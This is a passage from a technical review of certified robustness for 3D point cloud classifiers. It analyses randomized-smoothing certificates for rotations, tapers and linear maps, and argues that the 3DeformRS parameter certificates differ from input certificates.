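| Largest angle, any axis | Certified accuracy | Certified ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 78.5 | 89.4 |
| 10° | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| 15° | 55.5 | 63.1 |

They certified 81.3% of objects for all angles of rotation about the vertical axis alone. With a fixed axis, most failures were stable wrong answers. For rotation about any axis, at 15 degrees, only 7.6% of objects have a stable wrong answer, while 36.9% have no certificate.

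An object can lack a certificate even if no rotation changes the answer. The jitter may have blurred the shape too much, or the gap may have been too large, and a single weak vote among thousands is enough to lose the certificate. Chu and colleagues don't report any attacks on the uncertified objects, so it's unclear how many are vulnerable to rotation.

Their results also cover rotations in Euler angles, which describe a rotation as three successive turns about the x-, y- and z-axes. 3DCertify uses this form, as does *3DeformRS* (2022), which smooths over the parameters of a deformation. Chu and colleagues convert between the two descriptions by proving that three turns of at most φ each, for φ up to 90 degrees, always combine into a single rotation of at most 2φ. The proof uses the trace of the rotation matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals 1 + 2 cos θ for a rotation by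 θ. The smallest trace that three such turns can produce is 3cos²φ − sin³φ, which is never less than 1 + 2 cos 2φ.

A certificate for 10 degrees about any axis therefore covers all Euler angles within 5 degrees, and Chu and colleagues report the same 69.2% for both. They report 81.4% for Euler angles within 2 degrees. These figures are pessimistic. Three turns of up to 5 degrees combine to at most about 8.8 degrees, and the possible combinations fill only about a quarter of the range that the 10-degree certificate covers.

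### Cheaper tests at each rotation

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer noisy copies per rotation and a finer grid. With unanimous votes, 1,000 copies per rotation certify a radius of 2.14σ, compared with 2.94σ for 10,000. Making M about 1.4 times larger compensates for the smaller radius and multiplies the number of rotations by 2.6, so the total number of noisy copies falls almost fourfold. Objects with closer votes would benefit less or might lose their certificate.

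Another option is to use a different certificate for small coordinate changes. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) splits each cloud into 32 smaller clouds of 128 points, and its certificates beat randomized smoothing at every perturbation size tested. It takes 32 network runs per rotation instead of 10,000, so the grid with M = 10 would take about 400,000 runs. This is promising, but the experiment compared the method only with smoothing at σ = 0.5, which is a lot of noise for small perturbations. The clouds also have more than 64 points, so ‖x‖ could be larger and the grid might have to be finer.

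*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) goes further and replaces the certificate with a test that takes little compute and is calibrated on sample inputs. For photographs at a radius of 0.14, this method certified 56.1% of inputs with one network run each, while randomized smoothing certified 70.1% with 1,950. Both run counts exclude 50 runs to choose the label. The method's guarantee is weaker than smoothing's. It limits how often, on average over future inputs, the test approves an answer that an allowed change has flipped, and the limit was 5% in this experiment.

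A guarantee that holds on average is a poor fit for the grid, because one false approval among its 12,600 rotations can invalidate the certificate. Dividing the 5% allowance among the rotations would leave each with about 4 in a million. By the method's calibration formula, that requires at least 250,000 sample objects, about twenty times as many as ModelNet40 contains. It might work better to compute the entire grid for a few hundred objects and calibrate one fast test against each object's overall result. The guarantee would then be an average over objects. But the published experiment covers changes within a fixed distance, so this approach would require adapting the calibration to rotations.

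### Uniform noise over all rotations

All of these savings still require the grid. Random rotations could remove it if their distribution remains easy to analyze under an attack. The simplest such distribution is the uniform one, or Haar measure. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, define it by the property that composing every rotation in a set with the same extra rotation leaves the set's measure unchanged.

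The argument for a uniform angle about one axis therefore also applies to SO(3). An attacker's rotation leaves the combined rotation uniformly random, so the ideal vote, with infinitely many copies, is the same for every rotation of the object. In practice, if the lower bound on A's share from a single batch of copies is above one half, A is the answer at every rotation, with the stated confidence.

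Smoothing with uniformly random rotations lowers accuracy. Most of these rotations are large, with an average angle of about 126 degrees and fewer than 1% within 30 degrees of the original pose. The base classifier therefore has to recognise objects at almost any orientation, and the smoothed classifier can't use orientation even when it would help tell two classes apart.

*Triangle-Net* reports 79.1% accuracy for a PointNet trained and tested on arbitrary rotations, which gives a rough idea of the accuracy lost. If the test rotations were uniform, at least 58% of objects must be recognised at more than half of all orientations, because otherwise the average would be lower. For those objects, the ideal vote is correct at every rotation. This 58% is slightly above the 55.5% that Chu and colleagues certify for 15 degrees, and the true figure is probably well above 58%. The comparison is loose,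 since the two experiments may have used different numbers of points, and a sampled vote would abstain on objects recognised at close to half of all orientations.

The loss of accuracy may be even smaller for newer networks, such as those Chowdhury and colleagues retrained on rotated objects. Networks whose design makes their output independent of rotation get the same invariance without a vote.

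### Noise that depends only on the angle

Uniform noise protects against every rotation, which is more than some applications need. A compromise is to make small rotations more likely than large ones, with all axes equally likely. The noise density then depends only on the rotation's angle.

With this noise, the attacked distribution has the same shape as the original but is centred on the attack α. The distance between two rotations is the angle of the rotation that takes one to the other. By symmetry, the Neyman–Pearson bound depends on the angle of α but not on its axis. The density ratio at any rotation depends only on its distances from the two centres, so the probabilities are integrals over two variables. A computer could tabulate them once for a range of noise widths and attack angles, and the same table would work for every object. The table would also have to account for attack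 angles between its entries.

If the noise is narrow, the curvature of SO(3) hardly matters, so the certified radius should be close to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius for a fixed axis. A thousand randomly rotated copies might then replace the 126 million in the grid.

Much of the mathematics already exists in differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing whether any one person's record was in the data. *Differentially private inference framework for Riemannian manifold data* (2026) describes a Gaussian version that measures privacy by how well a hypothesis test on the published output can distinguish two neighbouring datasets. The measure is a single number μ, and a smaller μ means the datasets are harder to tell apart.

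Smoothing involves the same kind of test, with the original and attacked noise in place of the two datasets. If μ(R) is the value for noise distributions centred R apart, class A keeps a share of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ(R) ),

and the answer is safe when Φ⁻¹(p_A) > μ(R). For ordinary Gaussian noise μ(R) is R/σ, which gives back the bound of Cohen and colleagues.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy on Riemannian Manifolds* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of the Gaussian for curved spaces and gives an algorithm that calculates μ on any space of constant curvature. SO(3) has constant curvature when distance is measured by angle, though the paper's simulations used spheres. The algorithm relies on random sampling, but a certificate would need a guaranteed upper bound on μ. Careful numerical integration could probably provide one.

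*Geometric Renyi Differential Privacy* (2026) also shows how to move gradually from narrow to uniform noise, using a random walk of tiny steps. On positively curved spaces, which include SO(3), the walk's position gradually stops depending on where it started. A short walk would certify small rotations with little loss of accuracy, and a very long one would approach uniform noise.

No published certificate seems to use noise on SO(3) itself. Fischer and colleagues used SegCertify to certify fixed-axis rotations of point clouds, with parameter radii of 0.17 and 0.085 (about 10 and 5 degrees if the units are radians) at noise levels of 0.25 and 0.125. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew because they hadn't trained the network for rotations. Schuchardt and Günnemann come closer mathematically by computing a Neyman–Pearson bound that averages over all of SO(3), but they add noise to the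 coordinates and assume that the network is already invariant to rotation.

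## Tapering and general linear maps

Like general rotations, tapers and linear maps aren't additive. Tapers aren't even composable. Linear maps are composable, but an attack changes the shape of the noise as well as its centre.

### Two tapers in a row

Barr (1984), in *Global and local deformations of solid primitives*, introduced tapering as a modelling operation for computer graphics, along with twisting and bending. The version that Chu and colleagues certify moves each point to

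(x(1 + θz), y(1 + θz), z).

With θ = 0.2, the slice at height 0.5 grows by 10% and the slice at height −0.5 shrinks by 10%. A taper by θ₁ followed by one by θ₂ scales the slice at height z by

(1 + θ₁z)(1 + θ₂z) = 1 + (θ₁ + θ₂)z + θ₁θ₂z².

The last term prevents two tapers from combining into a single taper. Two tapers of 0.2 scale the slice at z = 1 by 1.44, while a single taper of 0.4 scales it by 1.40. A taper of 0.44 would match at z = 1, but it would scale the slice at z = −1 by 0.56 instead of the double taper's 0.64. A taper of −0.2 doesn't undo a taper of 0.2 either, because the combined factor is 1 − 0.04z².

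Two tapers of 0.2 put every point of a cloud in the unit ball within 0.016 of where a single taper of 0.4 would put it. But the proof for parameter noise requires the two results to be exactly equal, so Chu and colleagues again use coordinate noise and a grid.

### A grid with one parameter

To cover every taper between −R and R, they test the M + 1 evenly spaced values

θ_j = (2j/M − 1)R, for j = 0, 1, …, M.

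Neighbouring values are 2R/M apart, so every θ in the range is within R/M of a tested one. Changing θ by a small amount Δ moves a point sideways by Δ·r|z|, where r is the point's distance from the axis. In a ball of radius 1, r² + z² is at most 1, which means that r|z| is at most ½. Each of the N points is therefore within R/(2M) of its position in the nearest tested cloud, and the covering gap for the whole cloud is at most

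R√N / (2M).

For 64 points, R = 0.2 and M = 10, this is 0.08. The certificate requires class A to win at all 11 tapers, with σΦ⁻¹(p_j) at least 0.08 at each. If σ is 0.1, each p_j must be at least 79%. With 10,000 noisy copies per taper, the base classifier runs 110,000 times, compared with 126 million times for the rotation grid with M = 10.

Because there is only one parameter, halving the gap just doubles the computation, and a finer grid allows less noise. With M = 100, the gap is 0.008, and noise of σ = 0.02 would require a p_j of only 66%. Chu and colleagues don't report the M and σ they used for tapering.

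The bound is also somewhat pessimistic because it assumes every point lies on the surface of the ball at 45 degrees to the axis, where a taper moves it furthest. A program could instead compute r²z² for each point of the actual cloud. For points spread evenly over the sphere, this lowers the gap in the example from 0.08 to 0.058.

### Results for tapering alone and in combination

Chu and colleagues also certify tapering combined with rotation about the same axis, and with both rotation and twist. The three can be applied in any order, because none of them changes heights and each slice can be scaled before or after it turns. Twist and rotation without tapering are additive, but once a taper is added, the whole combination has to be certified using a grid with coordinate noise.

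These grids use the same spacing, 2/M, for every parameter (angles are in radians). If R is the largest taper, the bounds on the covering gap are

√( N(1 + 4(1 + R)²) ) / (2M) for taper with rotation, and

√( N(1 + (27/4)(1 + R)²) ) / (2M) for all three.

The factor (1 + R)² appears because points in an enlarged slice move further when the slice turns. Suppose the cloud has 64 points and the gap must again be 0.08. Tapers of up to 0.2 took 11 grid points. Adding rotations of up to 1 degree raises the number to about 80, and adding twists of up to 20 degrees raises it to about 7,900.

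The table gives percentages of ModelNet40 test objects for a PointNet with 64 points.

| Transformation | Range | Certified accuracy | Certified ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taper | ±0.1 | 78.1 | 95.2 |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5 | 93.3 |
| Taper | ±0.5 | 66.0 | 91.2 |
| Taper with rotation | ±0.1, ±1° | 76.1 | 89.5 |
| Taper with rotation | ±0.2, ±1° | 72.9 | 86.1 |
| Twist, taper and rotation | ±10°, ±0.1, ±1° | 68.8 | 74.9 |
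| Twist, taper and rotation | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 63.1 | 68.7 |

At a taper of 0.2, CurveNet reaches 88.6%. The deterministic verifier from *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* certifies 23.9% for a slightly wider family of tapers.

The share of objects with a stable wrong answer rises from 16.8% at a range of 0.2 to 25.2% at 0.5. This can't happen with a single smoothed classifier, because an answer that is stable up to 0.5 is also stable up to 0.2. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, Chu and colleagues must have used a different network or more noise for the largest range. Most of the drop from 76.5% to 66.0% would then come from a less accurate classifier rather than from failed certificates.

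For twists of up to 20 degrees combined with rotations of up to 1 degree, only 3.5% of objects had no certificate. Adding tapers of up to 0.2 raised that share to 31.3%.

### A taper that is additive

A different formula for tapering avoids the grid, although Chu and colleagues don't consider it. Let the slice at height z grow by the factor exp(θz) instead of 1 + θz. Two such tapers multiply to

exp(θ₁z) · exp(θ₂z) = exp((θ₁ + θ₂)z),

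which is the taper by θ₁ + θ₂. The family is additive, so the smoothed classifier can use random tapers, and its answer is safe for |θ| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, a thousand unanimous votes would certify tapers of up to about 0.61.

Both formulas fit the usual meaning of "taper". Angelidis and Singh's *Space Deformations and their Application To Shape Modeling* describes Barr's taper as scaling x and y by any function of z that steadily rises or falls over an interval. The two shapes are nearly the same for small θ, because exp(θz) is 1 + θz plus about θ²z²/2.

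| θ | Factors at z = 1 and −1, linear | Factors at z = 1 and −1, exponential | Largest distance between matching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10, 0.90 | 1.105, 0.905 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 1.20, 0.80 | 1.221, 0.819 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 1.50, 0.50 | 1.649, 0.607 | 0.055 |

The linear taper turns a straight pole into a cone with straight sides, while the exponential taper gives the sides a slight curve. The exponential taper can always be undone, but a linear taper of 1 cannot, because it shrinks the bottom slice to a point. A larger linear taper flips that slice through its center.

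Researchers have used exponentials to solve similar problems for images. In *TSS* (2020), which supplied the general grid theorem, Li and colleagues write a change of contrast as multiplying every pixel by e^k, so that successive values of k add. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, use the same idea for gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power. Successive powers multiply, so their logarithms add. In both cases the exponential or logarithm only relabels the same set of transformations. With tapering it gives a slightly different set, because no relabelling of θ can remove the z² term. The grid is therefore needed because of the particular curve that Chu and colleagues chose, and tapering in general doesn't require one.

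The exponential taper also makes the combinations additive. A twist by α, a taper by β and a rotation by θ scale the slice at height z by exp(βz) and turn it by θ + αz, so all three parameters add. One batch of random copies would then certify every combination with

√( (α/σ₁)² + (β/σ₂)² + (θ/σ₃)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the noise widths for twist, taper and rotation. No one seems to have tested how accurate such a classifier would be. The random tapers must also use the same heights as the attack, so a program must not rescale the cloud in between.

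This certificate does not quite cover straight-sided tapers. Muravev and Petiushko faced a similar gap, because saving a gamma-corrected image with 8 bits per colour channel rounds its values and breaks the exact composition. They made the base classifier a vote over copies with enough coordinate noise to cover the rounding error. The total number of samples is then the product of the numbers used for the two votes, and certified accuracy dropped significantly. For straight-sided tapers, the 11-point grid is probably the better choice.

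### Noise on all nine entries of a matrix

A linear map sends each point p to (I + L)p, where I is the identity matrix and L is any 3×3 matrix. These maps include rotations, shears and stretches in every direction. Chu and colleagues measure the size of L by its *Frobenius norm* ‖L‖_F, the square root of the sum of its nine squared entries. A 10% stretch along one axis, a shear of 0.1 and a 5.8% enlargement of the whole object each give a norm of 0.1.

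Applying L₁ and then L₂ gives

(I + L₂)(I + L₁) = I + L₁ + L₂ + L₂L₁.

The result is again a linear map, but the product L₂L₁ keeps the parameters from adding. The smoothed classifier applies a random map I + E, where the nine entries of E are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. If an attacker has already applied L, each random copy is the original cloud under

(I + E)(I + L) = I + L + E(I + L).

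The attack moves the centre of the noise from 0 to L, as in an additive family, but it also changes the random part from E to E(I + L). The covariance of each row therefore changes from σ²I to σ²(I + L)ᵀ(I + L). For example, if the attacker stretches the object by 10% along the z-axis, the standard deviation of the noise in the third column of the matrix grows by 10%.

Chu and colleagues handle the two changes one at a time, much as *TSS* does for combined changes of brightness and contrast. They first change the shape of the noise while leaving its centre at 0, and calculate p̃_A, the smallest share of the votes that class A could keep. They then move the centre to L.

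For the change of shape, the Neyman–Pearson argument compares two Gaussians with the same centre and different widths. Their density ratio depends only on the distance from the centre in the directions that changed, so the worst-case boundary is a sphere instead of a flat plane. If the noise becomes k times as wide in three directions, with k above 1, the worst classifier answers A only inside the sphere, and A keeps a share of at least

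F( F⁻¹(p_A) / k² ).

If the noise becomes narrower, the worst classifier returns A only outside the sphere, and the share of A answers is at least 1 − F( F⁻¹(1 − p_A) / k² ). Here F is the chi-square distribution function with three degrees of freedom, which gives the probability that the sum of three squared standard Gaussians falls below a given value.

The matrix I + L has three stretching factors, k₁, k₂ and k₃ (its singular values). Each affects three of the nine directions, one for each row of E, so Chu and colleagues apply the bound three times. By Mirsky's theorem, the factors satisfy

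(k₁ − 1)² + (k₂ − 1)² + (k₃ − 1)² ≤ ‖L‖_F²,

and p̃_A is the lowest share that any permitted combination could produce. When some factors are above 1 and others below, the minimum has no simple formula, so they search over a grid of combinations and allow for the error in between.

Moving the centre is simpler. No direction has noise narrower than (1 − ‖L‖_F)σ, so the answer is safe if ‖L‖_F is less than (1 − ‖L‖_F)σΦ⁻¹(p̃_A). With t = σΦ⁻¹(p̃_A), this rearranges to

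‖L‖_F < t / (1 + t).

Since p̃_A depends on ‖L‖_F, a program has to check whether a candidate radius satisfies the condition. The certified radius is always below 1, however wide the noise is, because a map of norm 1 can flatten the object into a plane, and the flattened copies do not overlap the copies already counted.

The change of shape increases the σ needed for certification. If p_A is 0.99, certifying a norm of 0.1 requires a σ of at least 0.065, whereas 0.043 would be enough if only the centre moved. For a norm of 0.2, the figures are 0.21 and 0.086. When σ is 0.21, a typical E has a norm of about 0.6, three times the size of the attack, so the base classifier has to recognise badly distorted objects.

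Part of this loss comes from applying the bound three times. For a uniform enlargement of norm 0.2, the three applications lower A's share from 0.99 to 0.88, while treating all nine directions together would lower it only to 0.96.

PointNet's certified accuracy is 74.0% at a norm of 0.1 and 59.9% at 0.2. CurveNet again does better, with 77.7% at 0.2. Chu and colleagues give no certified ratios for linear maps, so it's unclear how many of the failures are wrong answers.

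A numerical method might give larger radii. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) bounds how fast the vote can change as the attack grows, and adds up these changes along a path from no attack to the full one. This method works for composable families, whether or not they are additive. But the paper tests it only on images and estimates the bound from samples, so a strict certificate would also have to account for the estimation error.

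### Rotations as a special case of linear maps

A certificate for all linear maps up to a given norm also covers the rotations among them. A rotation by θ about any axis has

‖L‖_F = 2√2 sin(θ/2),

so a norm of 0.1 corresponds to 4.1 degrees and a norm of 0.2 to 8.1 degrees. Used this way, the linear certificate looks poor. It covers 59.9% of objects for rotations of up to 8.1 degrees, while the rotation grid covers 69.2% for up to 10 degrees. It can never go beyond 41.4 degrees, where the norm reaches 1. Its advantage is that it needs only one batch of random copies.

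Much of this loss is avoidable. If I + L is a rotation matrix Q, then QᵀQ = I, and the covariance after the attack is σ²I, exactly as before. A rotation moves the centre of the noise without changing its shape, so there is no need for p̃_A or for the factor 1 − ‖L‖_F. The original argument for Gaussian noise applies directly, and the answer is safe for every rotation with

2√2 sin(θ/2) < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

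With σ = 0.21 and p_A = 0.99, this certifies rotations of up to 19.9 degrees about any axis. The general formula gives 8.1 degrees for the same votes.

This conclusion applies to the classifiers that Chu and colleagues tested, though they don't draw it. An object certified at a norm of 0.2 must have σΦ⁻¹(p̃_A) of at least 0.25. With at most 10,000 votes, their bound on p̃_A then implies that σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is at least 0.43, which is enough for every rotation of up to 17 degrees. The 59.9% certified at this norm therefore holds at that angle, whereas the grid certified 55.5% at 15 degrees with far more computation. The grid still seems better at small angles. It certified 78.5% at 5 degrees, while the 74.0% certified at a norm of 0.1 extends to 5.8 degrees.

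The sharper formula doesn't make the noisy inputs easier to classify. Random linear maps stretch and shear the object as well as rotating it, so the base classifier has to recognise distorted shapes that no rotation could produce.

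## Certifying parameters or certifying inputs: the 3DeformRS benchmark

Chu and colleagues needed a covering grid for tapers and for rotations about any axis, and a special calculation for linear maps. *3DeformRS*, which Pérez and colleagues published in the same year, handles all of these with one short formula because its theorem certifies the parameters of a deformation. Chu and colleagues instead certify the deformed point cloud itself. The two guarantees are the same for some families of deformations, but not for general rotations, tapers and linear maps.

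### Deformations as displacements

3DeformRS describes a deformation by how far it moves each point. If a deformation with parameter θ turns the cloud x into φ(x, θ), its displacement is

ν_θ(x) = φ(x, θ) − x,

which is one arrow per point. The smoothed classifier draws random parameters ε, adds ν_ε(x) to the cloud and takes the vote of the base classifier. The theorem says that the winner stays the same if the centre of the noise moves from 0 to any δ within the certified radius.

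For most deformations the noise is Gaussian, with the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For rotations, Pérez and colleagues instead draw each angle uniformly between −λ and λ, because angles beyond 180 degrees are redundant. The radius is then

|δ| < λ(p_A − p_B).

The case of a single angle shows why. Moving the centre by δ shifts an interval of length 2λ, so a share |δ|/(2λ) of the angles drops out and an equal share of new ones comes in. In the worst case, every angle that drops out was classified as A and every new one is classified as the runner-up. A remains the top class if its lead was more than twice that share. With several angles, the interval becomes a box and the radius limits the sum of the absolute values of the angles (an ℓ1 radius).

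As in TPC, each certificate uses 1,000 random copies and a failure probability of 0.001, so a unanimous vote gives a radius of 0.986λ. The formula understates the radius when λ is 180 degrees. The noise then covers the whole circle evenly, so any certified majority holds at every angle, but the formula gives an object with a p_A of 0.8 a radius of only 108 degrees.

The method comes from *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021), which worked on images. One version of DeformRS adds noise to the displacement of every pixel. It certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2 pixels, but shifting a whole 32×32 image by 2 pixels produces a displacement of length 64, well outside that radius. The other version adds noise to a few parameters, and it certified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 63.8% for *TSS*.

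Alfarra and colleagues caution that certificates like those of *TSS* are "not directly comparable" with theirs because the two assume different kinds of attack. In DeformRS, the attacker controls only the parameters for a given image, such as the pose of a face in a simulator, so the certificate doesn't have to account for resampling error. This probably explains part of the 28-point gap. 3DeformRS drops the resampling step because point clouds don't need it.

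### Four networks and ten deformations

Pérez and colleagues tested PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet. PointNet++ applies small PointNets to neighbourhoods of points in several stages, and DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and recomputes the links at every layer. All clouds had 1,024 points, and the ScanObjectNN scans had no background.

The table gives the *average certified radius*, in which a misclassified object counts as zero. The first number in each cell is for ModelNet40 and the second for ScanObjectNN. Rotation is in radians and twist in radians per unit of height.

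| Deformation | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about z | 2.64 / 0.30 | 1.45 / 0.38 | 1.29 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Rotation about x, z | 0.31 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.31 |
| Rotation about x, y, z | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.29 |
| Shear | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.37 | 0.56 / 0.51 |
| Twist | 2.48 / 0.90 | 1.66 / 0.89 | 1.78 / 0.92 | 1.51 / 1.24 |
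| Taper | 0.50 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 1.09 / 1.02 |
| Translation | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.18 / 0.10 | 1.32 / 0.19 |
| Linear map | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.20 |
| Linear map with translation (affine) | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.14 |
| Coordinate noise | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.08 |

PointNet's average of 2.64 radians (151 degrees) for z-rotation is close to the most it could achieve. A unanimous vote with λ at 180 degrees certifies 3.10 radians, and PointNet classifies 85.9% of the unaltered objects correctly, which would give an average of 2.66. But when objects are rotated about all three axes, the average drops to 0.21 radians, or 12 degrees shared among the three angles.

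This is explained by PointNet's ModelNet40 weights, which came from the 3DCertify project and were trained on objects rotated about the z-axis but never on tilted ones. On ScanObjectNN, where PointNet was not trained on z-rotations, its z-rotation average is the lowest of the four.

The designs are also hard to compare because they were trained differently. CurveNet's ModelNet40 weights came from training on rescaled and shifted objects, while PointNet++ and DGCNN were trained without augmentation. CurveNet averages 1.32 for translation on ModelNet40 but only 0.19 on ScanObjectNN, where it was trained without shifts. Its average for z-rotation is only 0.76 radians, or about 44 degrees, whereas Chu and colleagues trained a CurveNet for this rotation and certified 85.4% of objects over the full circle.

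To test the effect of training, Pérez and colleagues retrained PointNet++ and DGCNN separately on z-rotation, rotation about all three axes, translation and twist. Training on a deformation significantly increased certified accuracy for that deformation. Some of the benefit carried over to other deformations. For example, training on twist also helped with rotation, which makes sense because a twist rotates each slice of the object. Accuracy on unaltered objects changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

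### The drop on real scans

Most averages are lower on ScanObjectNN, and differences in training can't explain all of the drop. For z-rotation, PointNet++ falls from 1.45 to 0.38 and DGCNN from 1.29 to 0.32, although neither was trained with augmentation on either dataset. Their plain accuracy falls much less, from 90% to 84% for PointNet++ and from 90% to 78% for DGCNN.

Missing surfaces in the scans are one likely cause. Another is that ModelNet40 contains bottles, vases and cones, which look almost the same when rotated about their own axis. Chowdhury and colleagues left such categories out of their benchmark because including them makes networks seem less sensitive to rotation than they are.

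A third possibility is that "z" doesn't always mean vertical. CurveNet comes last for z-rotation and twist on ModelNet40 but first for both on ScanObjectNN, and Pérez and colleagues suspect that something peculiar to ModelNet40 is the cause. The code for *3DeformRS* loads a different copy of ModelNet40 for CurveNet than for the other networks, and copies of the dataset differ in whether y or z points up. If y points up in CurveNet's copy, a z-rotation tips the objects over instead of turning them about the vertical axis. The ScanObjectNN scans could have the same problem. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

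The drop also has exceptions. On the real scans, PointNet and PointNet++ have higher averages for tapering, and PointNet++ is slightly better for translation.

### What an average radius can hide

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. Its votes are unanimous at any noise level, so large radii on the few objects it classifies correctly can offset the zeros on all the others. For example, a network that labelled every object "chair" would be right on 100 of the 2,468 ModelNet40 test objects. With λ at 180 degrees, its average certified radius for rotation about x, y and z would be 0.13 radians, more than half of PointNet's 0.21.

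With Gaussian noise, progress on easy objects also raises the average far more than progress on hard ones. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Uniform noise avoids this problem because its radius grows in proportion to the lead, so going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.018λ. The rotation rows therefore suffer less from this distortion than the others. But even in those rows, one object certified for the full circle adds as much to the average as ten certified for 18 degrees.

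Certified accuracy at several radii is more informative, and Pérez and colleagues plot it for every network and deformation. It generally falls faster with radius for deformations with more parameters. They take this to mean that complex deformations are harder to resist, which is plausible, though the units differ too much for a strict comparison.

### Choosing the noise for each object

Each σ or λ defines a different smoothed classifier, and the best choice depends on the size of the deformation. Pérez and colleagues therefore certify with many noise levels (20 in their published example) and plot an "envelope", the highest certified accuracy at each radius. No single classifier achieves the whole curve. When comparing their results with 3DCertify, they instead describe the envelope as using each object's largest certified radius.

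Taking the largest of 20 certified radii for each object favours overestimates. If each certificate carries a 0.1% risk of error, the overall risk could be as high as 2%. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes using Bonferroni's correction for repeated attempts. Here, it would limit each certificate's risk to 0.005% to keep the overall risk at 0.1%.

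With 1,000 unanimous votes, this correction lowers the largest Gaussian radius only from 2.46σ to 2.33σ and the largest uniform radius only from 0.986λ to 0.980λ. Pérez and colleagues also report that the average radius for rotation about x, y and z stayed at about 0.22 for failure probabilities from 1% down to 0.001%. Another solution is to choose the noise level using one batch of copies and certify with a fresh batch.

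Neither solution fixes a second problem. The theorem compares two votes with the same noise, but a system that tunes σ to its input may choose a different σ once an attacker has altered that input, and then the two votes are not guaranteed to agree. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) address this in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* by storing earlier inputs and their certified regions. If a new input falls inside an old region but gets a different answer, the system returns the old answer. This keeps the answers consistent but makes them depend on the order of the inputs. If the altered version of an object arrives first and gets a wrong answer, the system can repeat that answer for the original object. Conflicting regions never occurred in the paper's experiments.

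Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much σ can vary without a memory. For CIFAR-10 images with a p_A of 0.999, no certificate is possible if σ at the altered image is less than 95.3% of σ at the original. The limit is strict because each image has 3,072 numbers. With a single angle, the same worst-case argument lets σ vary much more. For example, if σ falls from 30 to 15 degrees while an attacker turns the object by 20 degrees, a class that had 99% of the original vote keeps at least 97% of the vote. A certificate for fixed-axis rotation could therefore allow for changes in σ, although the simplest option is to use one σ for every object.

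*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) chooses the noise from the clean input and keeps it fixed for every alteration. The theorem then holds, but a system that receives only the altered input can't determine which noise to use. The main guarantee of 3DeformRS has a similar limitation.

### Two different votes

Suppose an attacker deforms the cloud x with parameter δ. The theorem in *3DeformRS* is about votes of the form

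h( φ(x, δ + ε) ),

where h is the base classifier. Computing them requires the original cloud x. A deployed system receives only the deformed cloud φ(x, δ), so its votes are

h( φ( φ(x, δ), ε ) ).

A guarantee about the first vote is a *parameter certificate*, and a guarantee about the second is an *input certificate*. The parameter certificate is valid for any deformation, because the proof holds however the network's answer depends on the parameters. It's useful for comparing networks when the original objects are available, or for tests in a simulator that sets the pose directly, but it protects a deployed system only if the two votes agree.

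They agree when the family is additive. Rotation about a fixed axis, shear and twist are additive, as shown earlier. So is translation, since moving a cloud by δ and then by ε moves it by δ + ε, and so is noise added to every coordinate. The theorem in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* states additivity as an assumption, but the one in 3DeformRS doesn't.

Pérez and colleagues nevertheless write that, for point clouds, their parametric certification is "equivalent to input certification", because point cloud networks use only the positions of the points. Moving an image's pixels is different from changing the pixel values that the network receives, whereas moving a point in a cloud directly changes the input. They illustrate this with the most general case, in which the parameters are the displacements of all N points. The attacked cloud is then x + δ, the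 system adds ε, and the result is x + δ + ε in both votes.

The argument is correct for that case, but it doesn't extend to every family with fewer parameters. There, the displacement depends on where the points are, and a deployed system calculates it from points that have already moved. The votes agree for every base classifier and every δ only if

ν_(δ+ε)(x) = ν_δ(x) + ν_ε(x + ν_δ(x)),

which is additivity written in terms of displacements. Their formula for the smoothed classifier leaves out the dependence of ν on x, which makes this condition easy to miss. No one seems to have published an objection to the equivalence claim, but the definitions are enough to show where it fails.

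### An example with Euler angles

In 3DeformRS, the three Euler rotations come in the order x, y, z. Suppose an attacker rotates an object by 30 degrees about z, and one of the random draws is a rotation of 20 degrees about x.

For the theorem's vote, the angles add to (20, 0, 30). The object turns 20 degrees about x and then 30 degrees about z, which moves its top from (0, 0, 1) to (0.17, −0.30, 0.94).

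The deployed system receives an object that has already turned about z and then applies its random turn about x, so the top ends up at (0, −0.34, 0.94). The final pose has Euler angles of about (17.5, −9.8, 28.5) instead of (20, 0, 30). The two poses differ by a rotation of 10.3 degrees.

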